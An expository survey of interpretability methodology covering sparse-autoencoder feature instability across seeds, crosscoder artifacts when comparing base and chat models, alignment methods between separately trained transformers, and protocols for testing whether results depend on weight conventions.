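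Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds often learn different features. Researchers usually say that a feature reappears if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder vector in the other dictionary. Rescaling features doesn't change these cosines, so it can't make a missing feature reappear.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. After they scaled all decoder vectors to length 1, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did.

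The rarely reappearing features were not random, because together they covered similar parts of the activation space in different runs. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular features along the coordinate axes, and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The features from each run are perpendicular to one another, and the two sets span the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none of the features counts as reappearing.

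In GPT-2, removing a random sample of the features that reappeared reliably across runs harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

The features ranked most important can be less reproducible than features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one increased the model's prediction error. In five models with massive activations, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with up to 27 of 50 random features. Over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, so this pattern is limited to a small group of features.

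The first principal component explains most of this. Suppose it points along $(1,0)$ and the SAE must reconstruct $(10,0)$. One feature along $(1,0)$ with strength 10 can do it. So can two features along $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ with strengths of 8.33 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are equally good under TopK if they fit within $k$, and different runs learn different combinations. Removing one of the two features leaves $(5,6.67)$ or $(5,-6.67)$, which adds a large error in the second coordinate, previously zero. The feature then looks very important, although another run may not contain it.

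Adding an L1 penalty to TopK favours the single feature, whose strength is 10, over the pair, whose strengths add up to 16.7. This comparison depends on the decoder vectors having unit length, since longer vectors could make the pair's strengths arbitrarily small. In GPT-2, 94.9% of the 50 most important features reappeared with the penalty, compared with 6.4% without it, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

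For an existing dictionary, Delisle and Tan left out features whose squared cosine with the first component was at least 0.01. Between 77.5% and 96% of the 50 most important remaining features then reappeared. Training on activations without the first component gave similar improvements at the top of the ranking, but much of the instability remained, with 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary reappearing, depending on the model.

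Jedryszek and Crook tried to reduce instability with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. If the decoder vectors have length 1, the decoder's part of this penalty is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder. On small images of handwritten digits, 22.5% of active features reappeared when they combined the penalty with unit-length decoder vectors and an encoder that started as a copy of the decoder. The share was 2.9% with the penalty alone and 1.7% with the other two choices alone. They changed these two choices together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of decoder normalization.

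For TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M, the same penalty raised the share from under 2% to about 35% under a strict test that required both encoder and decoder vectors to match. In the dictionaries compared for steering, it cut the number of usable features from 16,384 to 1,699. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it, but only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary received a valid description and entered the test. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size for comparison.

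## Comparing two models

Researchers often compare two models, for instance to find out what a language model learned when its developers turned it into a chatbot. Each model has its own arbitrary coordinates. Suppose model A represents French text along $(1,0)$ and model B along $(0,1)$. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0, but rotating B's residual stream by 90 degrees gives an equivalent form of B in which the similarity is 1.

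Sweeney proves that no procedure can find the right map between two models' coordinates from their outputs alone. Changing one model's coordinates can leave its outputs the same, so the procedure would return the same map even though the right map has changed. A comparison therefore needs something else that links the models, such as a shared ancestor or their activations on the same texts.

### One dictionary for two models

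A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse dictionary for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, study the version that compares a base model with its chat model. The encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and gives feature $j$ a single strength $f_j$. Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations:

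$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If the base model has no use for a feature, its decoder vector $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two decoder norms with the score

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

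A feature scores 0.5 when its norms in the base and chat models are equal, and 1 when its base norm is zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9. A chat-only feature's base norm is therefore at most a fifth of its chat norm. Earlier researchers interpreted chat-only features as concepts the model learned during fine-tuning.

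### How the L1 loss produces false novelty

The original crosscoder adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_j f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the squared reconstruction errors. As in an ordinary SAE, this shrinks every contribution by $\lambda/2$, but separately for each model. With $\lambda=1$, a feature that should contribute 2 to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation contributes 1.5 and 0 instead. Its score should be 0.875, below the chat-only range, but the shrinkage raises it to 1. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

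The ratio between the two contributions changes because the penalty adds the two norms. If we instead treated both activations as one long vector and penalised $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, both contributions would shrink but keep their ratio of 1 to 4.

The other failure, Latent Decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in both models, and all nonzero decoder vectors have length 1. A shared feature has a penalty of $3\times(1+1)=6$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate together have a total penalty of $3+3=6$ and give the same reconstruction. Training can therefore end with a chat-only feature that looks new, even though a base-only feature represents the same concept.

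Training with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty removes both problems in principle, because BatchTopK does not penalize decoder norms and it counts the twins as two active features when one would be enough.

### Testing the chat-only features

To find false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It asks how large a multiple of the feature's chat contribution best fits the base activations:

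$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The same fit on the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one. For example, suppose a feature with a unit decoder vector has strength 2 on two texts. If the chat activations have a component of 2 along that vector on both texts and the base activations have a component of 1, then $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is 1, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5.

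Repeating the fit separately on the base decoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error shows which failure occurred. If the feature helps explain the error, the cause is Complete Shrinkage. If it helps explain the reconstruction, other features represent the same information instead, which indicates Latent Decoupling.

The main experiment compared layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using crosscoders with 73,728 features, about 100 of them active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, of which 2,132 (67.1%) had a ratio above 0.6 and so counted as false. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 chat-only features, of which one counted as false. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs of models.

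| Fine-tuned model | L1: features labelled new | False | BatchTopK: features labelled new | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical texts | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores on Gemma, 979 had both diagnostic ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. The short BatchTopK lists therefore don't mean that this crosscoder found fewer real differences.

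The problem also appeared in a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same layer of the same two models. It had 16,384 features, 265 of them chat-only. On the test for Latent Decoupling, 17.7% of the chat-only features fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared features, and signs of Complete Shrinkage were even stronger than in the new L1 crosscoder. However, many of the chat-only features passed, so the list contains real differences between the models as well as false ones created by the L1 loss.

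Minder and colleagues then checked whether the labels matter for behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features reduced the gap by 50%, and the lower-scoring half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, Latent Scaling identified the more useful half of the features, but the norm score did not. Adding all features reduced the gap by about 78% for both crosscoders. So the L1 crosscoder had captured much the same difference between the models, but its decoder norms did not reliably show which features contained that difference.

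Passing the test does not prove that fine-tuning created a concept. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly parallel decoder vectors, and in 60% of these pairs the two features mostly activated on different texts. The chat model may therefore have kept an old direction and started to use it in new contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish such a change from a new concept.

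### Scale between the models

Rescaling a single crosscoder feature multiplies both of its decoder norms by the same factor, so the norm score doesn't change. But if we double the chat model's residual stream and adjust its weights to keep its outputs the same, every chat decoder vector must double too, and the score of a shared feature moves from 0.5 to 0.75. A factor of 1.25 would move the score to the edge of the shared range, and a factor of 5 would make the feature chat-only.

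A milder version of this shift occurs in Gemma, where Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's larger activations raise the scores of shared features. To the extent that all features shift by the same factor, the shift is a scale convention, and dividing each model's activations by their average length removes it. If some directions grew more than others, that difference remains after the division and is a real change in the model. Growth relative to earlier layers would also be a real change, but it can't be detected from a single layer's activations.

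Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, by contrast, are artifacts of the training objective and occur even when both models have the same scale. But a difference in scale can make them worse. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty reduces a feature's contribution to each model from 0.8 to 0.3, and the feature correctly scores 0.5. If we halve the base model's residual stream before training, the feature's contribution to that model should be 0.4, but the penalty reduces it to zero. The feature now scores 1, although the base model computes the same function as before.

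Latent Scaling has its own convention, that the two models share coordinates, because it compares the chat decoder vector directly with base activations. Rotating only the chat model's coordinates would not change the norm score, since rotation preserves lengths, but the base fit would fall to around zero for most features, so they would look new. The test works for Gemma because the chat model inherited its coordinates from the base model.

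### What later crosscoders changed

BatchTopK still favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error more than a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model. This matters when fine-tuning makes only a narrow change, such as adding a single false belief, because the change rarely shows up and contributes little to the total error.

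Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore keep BatchTopK but add a loss for the difference between the two activations:

$$\Big\|(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2.$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features. The sum runs only over the remaining set $N$, so the shared features can't account for the difference. In tests on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method found features that changed the trained behaviour when researchers steered with them.

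They still use decoder norms to choose which features to examine. They rank features by $\|d^{\text{base}}\|/(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{ft}}\|)$ and take the three most specific to the fine-tuned model. A feature with a base norm of 1 and a fine-tuned norm of 4 scores 0.2 on this formula but 0.875 on the earlier one, so thresholds set for one formula don't apply to the other.

The new loss also depends more on shared coordinates than the original crosscoder does. If the fine-tuned model's activations were all 10% longer, the difference would include a tenth of every base activation. Rotating one model's activations would make even perfectly shared features appear in the difference. This dependence is acceptable when comparing a model with its direct descendant, but not when comparing two models trained separately.

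### Tools for models without shared coordinates

To compare two separately trained models, researchers run both on the same texts and collect their activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token. They subtract each column's mean, then look for a map between the columns of $X$ and $Y$ or compute a similarity score.

Signed-permutation matching pairs each coordinate of one model with a coordinate of the other to maximize the sum of the absolute correlations. The sign of each correlation shows whether the partner is reversed. Taking absolute values is essential in RMSNorm models because a reversed partner has the most negative correlation, so matching by signed correlation would not pair the two. Sweeney applied known signed permutations to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Matching by signed correlation recovered just under 50% of the pairs, while matching by absolute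 correlation recovered all of them.

Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal map $R$ that minimises $\|XR-Y\|_F$. If $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$, the answer is $R=UV^\top$.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows more. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the previous ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't fit a map. In its linear form it is

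$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Suppose $X$ has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and $Y$ is a copy of $X$ with the first coordinate three times as large. All canonical correlations are 1, because rescaling the first coordinate undoes the stretch, but linear CKA is 0.78. Rotating either matrix changes neither result.

| Result | Signed permutation of one model | Rotation of one model | Common scale of one model | Any invertible map of one model |
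|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates compared by number | changes | changes | same for correlations | changes |
| Quality of a signed-permutation match | same | changes | same for correlations | changes |
| Quality of a Procrustes fit | same | same | same after normalising total size | changes |
| Linear CKA | same | same | same | changes |
| CCA correlations | same | same | same | same |
| Crosscoder norm score, for a converted crosscoder | same | same | changes | changes |
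| Latent Scaling | changes | changes | changes | changes |

Linear CKA suits the residual stream of an RMSNorm model because it ignores just the changes that the architecture allows there without altering the model's function. In a LayerNorm model, one should first subtract the mean from each activation vector. CCA is better suited to places where the architecture also allows stretching, such as the value vectors in an attention head. In the residual stream, CCA ignores differences in variance that no function-preserving change could have produced. CCA also needs plenty of data. If two unrelated models have 512 coordinates each and all the coordinates vary independently, any sample of fewer than 1,025 tokens gives at least one perfect correlation.

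### A rotation between Pythia models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained copies of a transformer differ mainly by a rotation. The study uses nine Pythia-70m models and several versions of a tiny transformer that checks nested brackets. The Pythia models have the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

McCann trained an SAE on each Pythia model and looked for matching decoder vectors across models. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann applied one model's SAE to another model's activations, the explained variance was negative from layer 2 onward, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. After McCann aligned the activations with a Procrustes rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the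 variance.

The rotations looked random. For an orthogonal $d\times d$ matrix $R$,

$$\|R-I\|_F=\sqrt{2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)},$$

and a random rotation has a trace near zero, so the expected distance for 512 coordinates is about 32.00. McCann measured an average of 31.99. A simple reordering of the coordinates could give the same distance, but the nearest permutation was still 29.6 away, and the eigenvalues of $R$ also resembled those of random rotations. It seems safe to conclude that these models share no coordinate axes. That doesn't establish that a rotation turns one model into another, because Procrustes returns an orthogonal matrix for any two sets of activations, and for unrelated ones it would look random too.

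### How similar decoders can fit a random rotation

McCann attributes the contradictory SAE results to decoder vectors that align and an encoder that reads from a rotated frame. But rotating the residual stream rotates both the decoder and encoder vectors. If two models had the same features up to a random rotation, a feature and its rotated copy would have an absolute cosine of around 0.04, and even the best match among 4,096 random vectors would reach only about 0.16. The observed cosine of 0.91 therefore needs another explanation.

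The most likely explanation for the similarity is that the SAEs began training from the same random weights. Their decoder vectors would then start out identical, and those that changed little during training would stay similar whatever the models had learned. McCann does not state which seeds the SAEs used, and the training and evaluation data came from only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, which is very little for a dictionary of this size. The similarity is also suspiciously high, since many features in one dictionary are missing from another even when both are trained on the same model.

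Training the SAEs from different random weights should lower the raw cosines to chance level. Rotating the decoder vectors by $R$ should then raise them again if the rotation account is right. Until someone reports the results of both checks, the high decoder similarity is weak evidence that the models share features.

### What the restored reconstruction measures

The recovered explained variance is less informative than it appears. McCann tests whether an SAE can reconstruct the rotated activations, but these activations don't have to match the first model's token by token to score well. In the bracket model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from another seed. A rotation that aligns the high-variance directions could therefore restore most of the score without aligning individual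 features.

Comparing when features activate is a stricter test. McCann ran the first model's SAE on both models' activations for the same texts and correlated each feature's activation strengths between the two models. In Pythia, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. The rotation recovers shared structure, but many features still activate differently in the two models.

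Comparing weights has also not yet shown that models trained from different seeds are equivalent forms of one model. For the bracket models, McCann searched over reorderings, rescalings, changes of basis inside heads and rotations of the residual stream. The search could match a model to itself almost perfectly, with a mean squared error around $10^{-10}$. Between seeds, the worst-matching weight matrix had an error of 0.26 to 0.30, even when the models shared their input and output weights. A better search might lower this error.

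McCann also presents the rotation as a way to transfer steering vectors, but in the experiments he adds the vectors to the other models without rotating them. In Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and number size changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure is a divergence between predictions, which has no sign and so can't show that an effect reversed. The experiments support the claim that unrotated vectors transfer badly, but they don't show how well rotated ones would work.

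### Models with a shared ancestor

In Sweeney's comparisons of published models, close relatives are usually best compared without any map between their coordinates. Fine-tuned models mostly keep the coordinates of their base model, closely enough that matching coordinates can identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched all of its coordinates to the same positions in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 91.5% for a sibling, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, from an earlier generation.

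Sweeney then moved trained objects between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, either unchanged or through a fitted map.

| Transfer | Unchanged | Fitted signed permutation | Fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, base to math (unexplained variance, lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.942 | 1.115 |
| LoRA accuracy, math to base | 0.844 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| LoRA accuracy, base to math | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
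| Steering effect, base to math | 1.176 | 1.144 | 1.342 |
| Steering effect, math to base | 0.938 | 0.851 | 0.794 |

The unchanged SAE did best by a wide margin, though a new SAE trained on the mathematics model left only 0.329 of the variance unexplained. The differences were small for LoRA adapters. In one direction, the rotated steering vector had a larger effect than the unchanged one, so keeping the original coordinates is a good default but doesn't always work best.

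A fitted map between two models can do worse than a known one because it contains estimation errors. Sweeney applied a known relabelling to copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps. Afterwards, the original relabelling still described the coordinates exactly, but matching pairs of the finished models by their activations recovered only 60.3% of the coordinates on average. Researchers who know how two models are related should use that knowledge before fitting a map.

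### Models from different training runs

Inherited coordinates don't help when comparing models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on one set of texts, then measured how much of the second model's activations the maps predicted on another set.

| Map | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Unchanged coordinates | −0.971 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
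| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 |

Using one set of standardized activations to predict an unrelated set, without changing coordinates, would give an $R^2$ of about −1, so −0.971 is close to no correspondence. Ridge regression, which can use any linear map but penalizes large weights, still left more than half the variance unexplained.

Part of the rotation's disadvantage comes from the scoring. Unlike a regression, a rotation can't shrink its predictions when the relation is noisy. The rotation's $R^2$ of 0.146 corresponds to an overall correlation of about 0.57 between the rotated and the actual activations, so allowing one common shrinkage factor would raise the $R^2$ to about $0.57^2\approx0.33$. The remaining gap to the regression's 0.467 comes from its freedom to stretch some directions more than others.

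### Why the two studies disagree

The studies appear to conflict largely because they measure different things. McCann's score is high when the SAE can reconstruct the rotated activations, while Sweeney's is high only when the activation for each token is right. Feature strengths in Pythia are modestly correlated, which suggests that McCann's models would also look less alike if compared token by token.

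Sweeney also standardizes the coordinates, which may make rotations fit worse because it can turn an exact rotation into a map that also stretches. Ridge regression could fit such a stretch, though, so standardizing alone doesn't explain why the $R^2$ for ridge regression is below one half.

The studies also treat layers differently. Sweeney fits one map to three layers together, while McCann fits a new rotation at each of seven positions in the network. If two models were equivalent forms of each other, one rotation would work at every layer, so Sweeney's single map is the stricter test of equivalence. Separate rotations suit the more modest aim of transferring an SAE at a single layer.

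Architecture is a less convincing explanation. Pythia uses LayerNorm and Qwen uses RMSNorm, but both allow a large family of rotations once the gains are folded, and neither makes separately trained models equivalent. The training recipe is a better candidate, since McCann's models differ only in their random seeds, whereas Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 belong to different generations. But the Qwen models are also about 20 times larger, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of recipe and size. Computing Sweeney's $R^2$ for the Pythia seeds would at least show how much of the disagreement is due to method.

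### What "the same feature" can mean

A descendant inherits its parent model's coordinates, so "the same feature" can mean the same direction in both models. For separately trained models, a claim about matching directions has to specify the kind of map used between the models and report how well it works on new texts. "The same up to rotation" is a stronger claim than "the same up to a linear map", because a general linear map is more flexible and can make more pairs of directions coincide.

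Researchers can compare features without a map between the two models by checking when the features activate. The correlation between two features' strengths over the same texts doesn't change when someone rewrites either model in an equivalent form and converts its dictionary to match, or rescales either feature. If the models share a vocabulary, researchers can also directly compare how the features affect the models' predictions.

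These criteria can disagree, and a match may be partial under all of them. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney found that 28 of 896 residual coordinates kept the same partner and sign across three kinds of text. For the ten pairs with opposite signs, pushing both partners in directions matched by the fitted sign changed the two models' logits with an average correlation of 0.185. Ignoring the sign reduced this to −0.010. The fitted signs therefore carry information about the models' behaviour, but a correlation of 0.185 is much too weak to show that the paired coordinates have the same function.

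Lee and Kondor precisely define the properties that linear probes can detect. They treat two activations as equivalent if every probe in a chosen set gives both the same score. With two independent probes, for example, this reduces a 4,096-coordinate activation to a point in a plane. If the probes for two models produce the same family of scores on the same inputs, the reduced spaces are the same up to a unique linear map, even if the models have different numbers of coordinates.

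Lee and Kondor used this idea to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for Mistral. The method also revealed cases where the chosen probes covered too little of what a monitor needed. Two models are the same in this sense only relative to a set of probes, and they can match on every probe while differing in every direction the probes don't cover.

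## Testing a result against a change of convention and reporting it

Measuring two equivalent forms of one model directly tests whether a result depends on convention, because the forms differ only in how their weights express the same function. Separately trained models compute different functions, so a measurement can differ between them for many other reasons. Kim, Karasan and Sweeney each ran a version of the equivalent-forms test, and their methods combine into six steps.

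1. State what the result is about. It may concern the computation the model performs or one particular weight file. Karasan requires invariance only of results that describe the function or the text under study, and not of results about one chosen set of coordinates.
2. Pick the function-preserving changes that apply to the part of the model being studied, and check with algebra that they are exact. If there are none, Kim's advice is to report that and stop, because an approximate change mixes its own errors into every later comparison.
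3. Rewrite the model, and convert any probe, dictionary or steering vector that belongs to it.
4. Confirm that the outputs match within rounding error. If they don't, the rewriting contains a mistake and the later steps mean nothing.
5. Repeat the measurement with the same texts and settings, and undo any known relabelling, so that a head that moved from position 3 to position 7 still counts as the same head.
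6. Compare the decision that follows from the measurement, such as which heads to delete, as well as the scores.

### Checking that the outputs match

Kim's published code rejects a rewriting if any logit moves by more than 0.01 or if more than 0.1% of predictions change. These limits are loose for a small model in 32-bit arithmetic, where Sweeney's permitted changes moved logits by at most 0.00013. Kim also turns off dropout, which sets activations to zero at random, and TF32, a faster but less precise mode of Nvidia processors. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic can show whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a wrong formula, because rounding errors should almost vanish while a mismatch caused by a wrong formula will stay the same.

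If the rewriting adds a vector to every token's unembedding, the comparison should use log probabilities, because the raw logits will shift.

### What to report

Kim's report has four fields. Let $R_0$ and $R_T$ be the scores before and after a rewriting $T$, and let $z$ be the logits:

$$\delta_f=\max_x\|z_\theta(x)-z_{T(\theta)}(x)\|_\infty,\qquad \rho_R=\mathrm{Spearman}(R_0,R_T),$$

$$O_k=\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R_0)\cap\mathrm{Top}_k(R_T)|}{k},\qquad \Delta_D=d\big(D(R_0),D(R_T)\big).$$

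The first field, $\delta_f$, is the largest change in any logit on any test input. The rank correlation $\rho_R$ is 1 if all components keep their order and −1 if the order reverses. The top-$k$ overlap $O_k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring components that stay in the top $k$, where $k$ should be the number the researcher uses. The last field uses a measure $d$ that suits the task to compare the decisions $D$, for example the share of examples that move to the other side of a threshold.

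Suppose four heads score 4, 3, 2 and 1 before the rewriting and 4, 1, 2 and 3 after it. The rank correlation is 0.2. The top two heads change from 1 and 2 to 1 and 4, so $O_2$ is 0.5. The Jaccard overlap of the same two lists is one third, so a report has to name the measure it uses.

If the scores become 12, 9, 6 and 3 instead, the rank correlation and the top-two overlap are both 1. But a rule that selects heads scoring above 5 now selects three, where before it selected none. Kim therefore also reports the ratio of the mean scores, here 3, to warn readers that fixed thresholds won't carry over. Scores very close to a threshold also need care, since rounding alone can move them across it.

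Some of Kim's pruning tests showed that a changed decision doesn't always affect performance, so a report should give both how much the conventions disagree about which heads to prune and how much accuracy differs as a result.

### Controls

A perfect match between outputs can mean that the code never changed the model, perhaps because it edited a copy. The test therefore also needs a deliberate change outside the permitted group, and if the outputs still match after that change, the comparison isn't working. Sweeney's independent sign flips in GPT-2 moved a logit by 105.8. In TinyLlama, leaving the biases that write to the residual stream unconverted moved a logit by 10.1.

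A second control repeats the measurement on the original model with a new random seed. Karasan used this to rule out random shuffling as the cause. If the measurement involves no randomness, repeating it on a fresh sample of texts serves a similar purpose. Comparing samples shows how large the effect is relative to ordinary sampling variation, but it doesn't test whether the result depends on the convention.

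It also helps to compute a score that the change of convention should not affect, such as the effect of ablating each head. If this score changes, the researcher has probably made a conversion error.

Results that rely on a fitted map between two models need one more control: shuffling one model's tokens so that its activations no longer correspond to the other's. After shuffling, Sweeney's matching procedure still assigned negative signs to about 49.7% of coordinates. Many negative signs in a fitted map are therefore not evidence that the coordinates point in opposite directions.

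Kim recommends repeating the test with three ranges of scale factors: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. If a decision is stable across all three, it can count as evidence about the function with respect to rescaling. If it changes only in the widest range, it is usable if the report states the scale convention. If it changes even in the narrowest range, it needs a canonical form or a different score. The narrowest range is still wider than the imbalance Kim found in published models, so comparing the published weights with their balanced form can show whether the problem arises in practice.

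Rotations have no comparable range of factors. Folding and centering can serve as the mild test for them because common software applies both, and a random rotation can serve as the extreme test.

### Choosing a repair

If a result changes when the convention changes, the researcher can report an invariant instead, measure in a named canonical form, or publish the rule that converts the result to other forms.

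An invariant is the best choice when the question doesn't require naming a direction. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists suitable quantities for the main freedoms. For rotations of the residual stream, it uses the matrix $XX^\top$, where each row of $X$ is one token's activation vector, so the entries are dot products between tokens. For attention heads, it uses the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

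These quantities have limits. Doubling the residual stream multiplies $XX^\top$ by four, so $XX^\top$ should be divided by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. In a model with RoPE, $W_Q^\top W_K$ gives the attention score only for a token attending to itself, and scores between tokens at other distances require $W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K$. Dot products between tokens do not determine which vector to add to steer the model.

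A canonical form, such as balanced weights or folded gains, suits measurements that need coordinates and existing code that expects ordinary weight matrices. The report should name the model version, the loading software and its settings. Kim also records a digital fingerprint of each model file and the software versions. One can test a canonical form by applying it to both the original and the rewritten model and checking that the resulting weights agree. They can disagree when the rule depends on comparing nearly equal values. For example, two principal components with variances of 5.00 and 4.99 can change places or mix when the sample of texts changes slightly.

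If other people will use an object, such as a steering vector, the natural fix is to provide a conversion rule. The table gives the rules for an orthogonal map $Q$ that turns each residual vector $x$ into $Qx$. Sweeney derives these rules for signed permutations. All except the last also hold for rotations if the gains are folded.

| Object | Converted form |
|---|---|
| Steering vector or probe $v$ | $Qv$ |
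| Matrix $W$ that reads the residual stream | $WQ^\top$ |
| Matrix $W$ and bias $b$ that write to it | $QW$ and $Qb$ |
| Dictionary encoder $E$, decoder $F$, decoder bias $b$ | $EQ^\top$, $QF$, $Qb$ |
| LoRA update $BA$ to a reading matrix | $B$ and $AQ^\top$ |
| LoRA update $BA$ to a writing matrix | $QB$ and $A$ |
| Adam's average gradient | same rule as the weights |
| Adam's average squared gradient | reordered, signs ignored |

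Adam stores one squared gradient per weight, but a rotation would require products of different gradients, which Adam does not store. Sweeney derived the rules for Adam algebraically but did not test them by resuming training.

Publishing the exact rule means others don't have to estimate it. In one fine-tuning run of Llama-3.2-1B, Sweeney estimated how coordinates matched between successive checkpoints and combined 750 of these estimates. Two bad estimates, six training steps apart, scrambled nearly all of the 2,048 coordinates, so the combined map recovered only 0.29% of them, even though most of the later estimates were perfect. Keeping the known map from the start of training recovered every coordinate.

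### The interaction basis

Balancing and folding set the scale of the weights, but they don't identify meaningful directions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proposed a canonical set of axes that was supposed to do both in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They hoped that removing the arbitrary part of a network's description would make the rest easier to interpret.

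They also counted more freedoms than the architecture provides, because they required only that outputs stay the same on the training data. Suppose one activation is twice another on all of that data, so $f_2=2f_1$. Weights of 1 and 1 on $f_1$ and $f_2$ then give $3f_1$, and so do weights of 3 and 0. The two settings would give different outputs on any input where $f_2 \neq 2f_1$.

Their interaction basis uses two matrices for each layer:

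$$G=\frac1n\sum_x f(x)f(x)^\top,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_x\sum_k \nabla_f y_k(x)\,\nabla_f y_k(x)^\top.$$

$G$ describes how the activations $f$ vary over $n$ inputs, and $M$ describes how strongly the outputs $y_k$ respond to each direction. The method first whitens the activations using $G$. It then rotates them to align with the eigenvectors of $M$ in the whitened coordinates, and drops directions that never vary or never affect the output.

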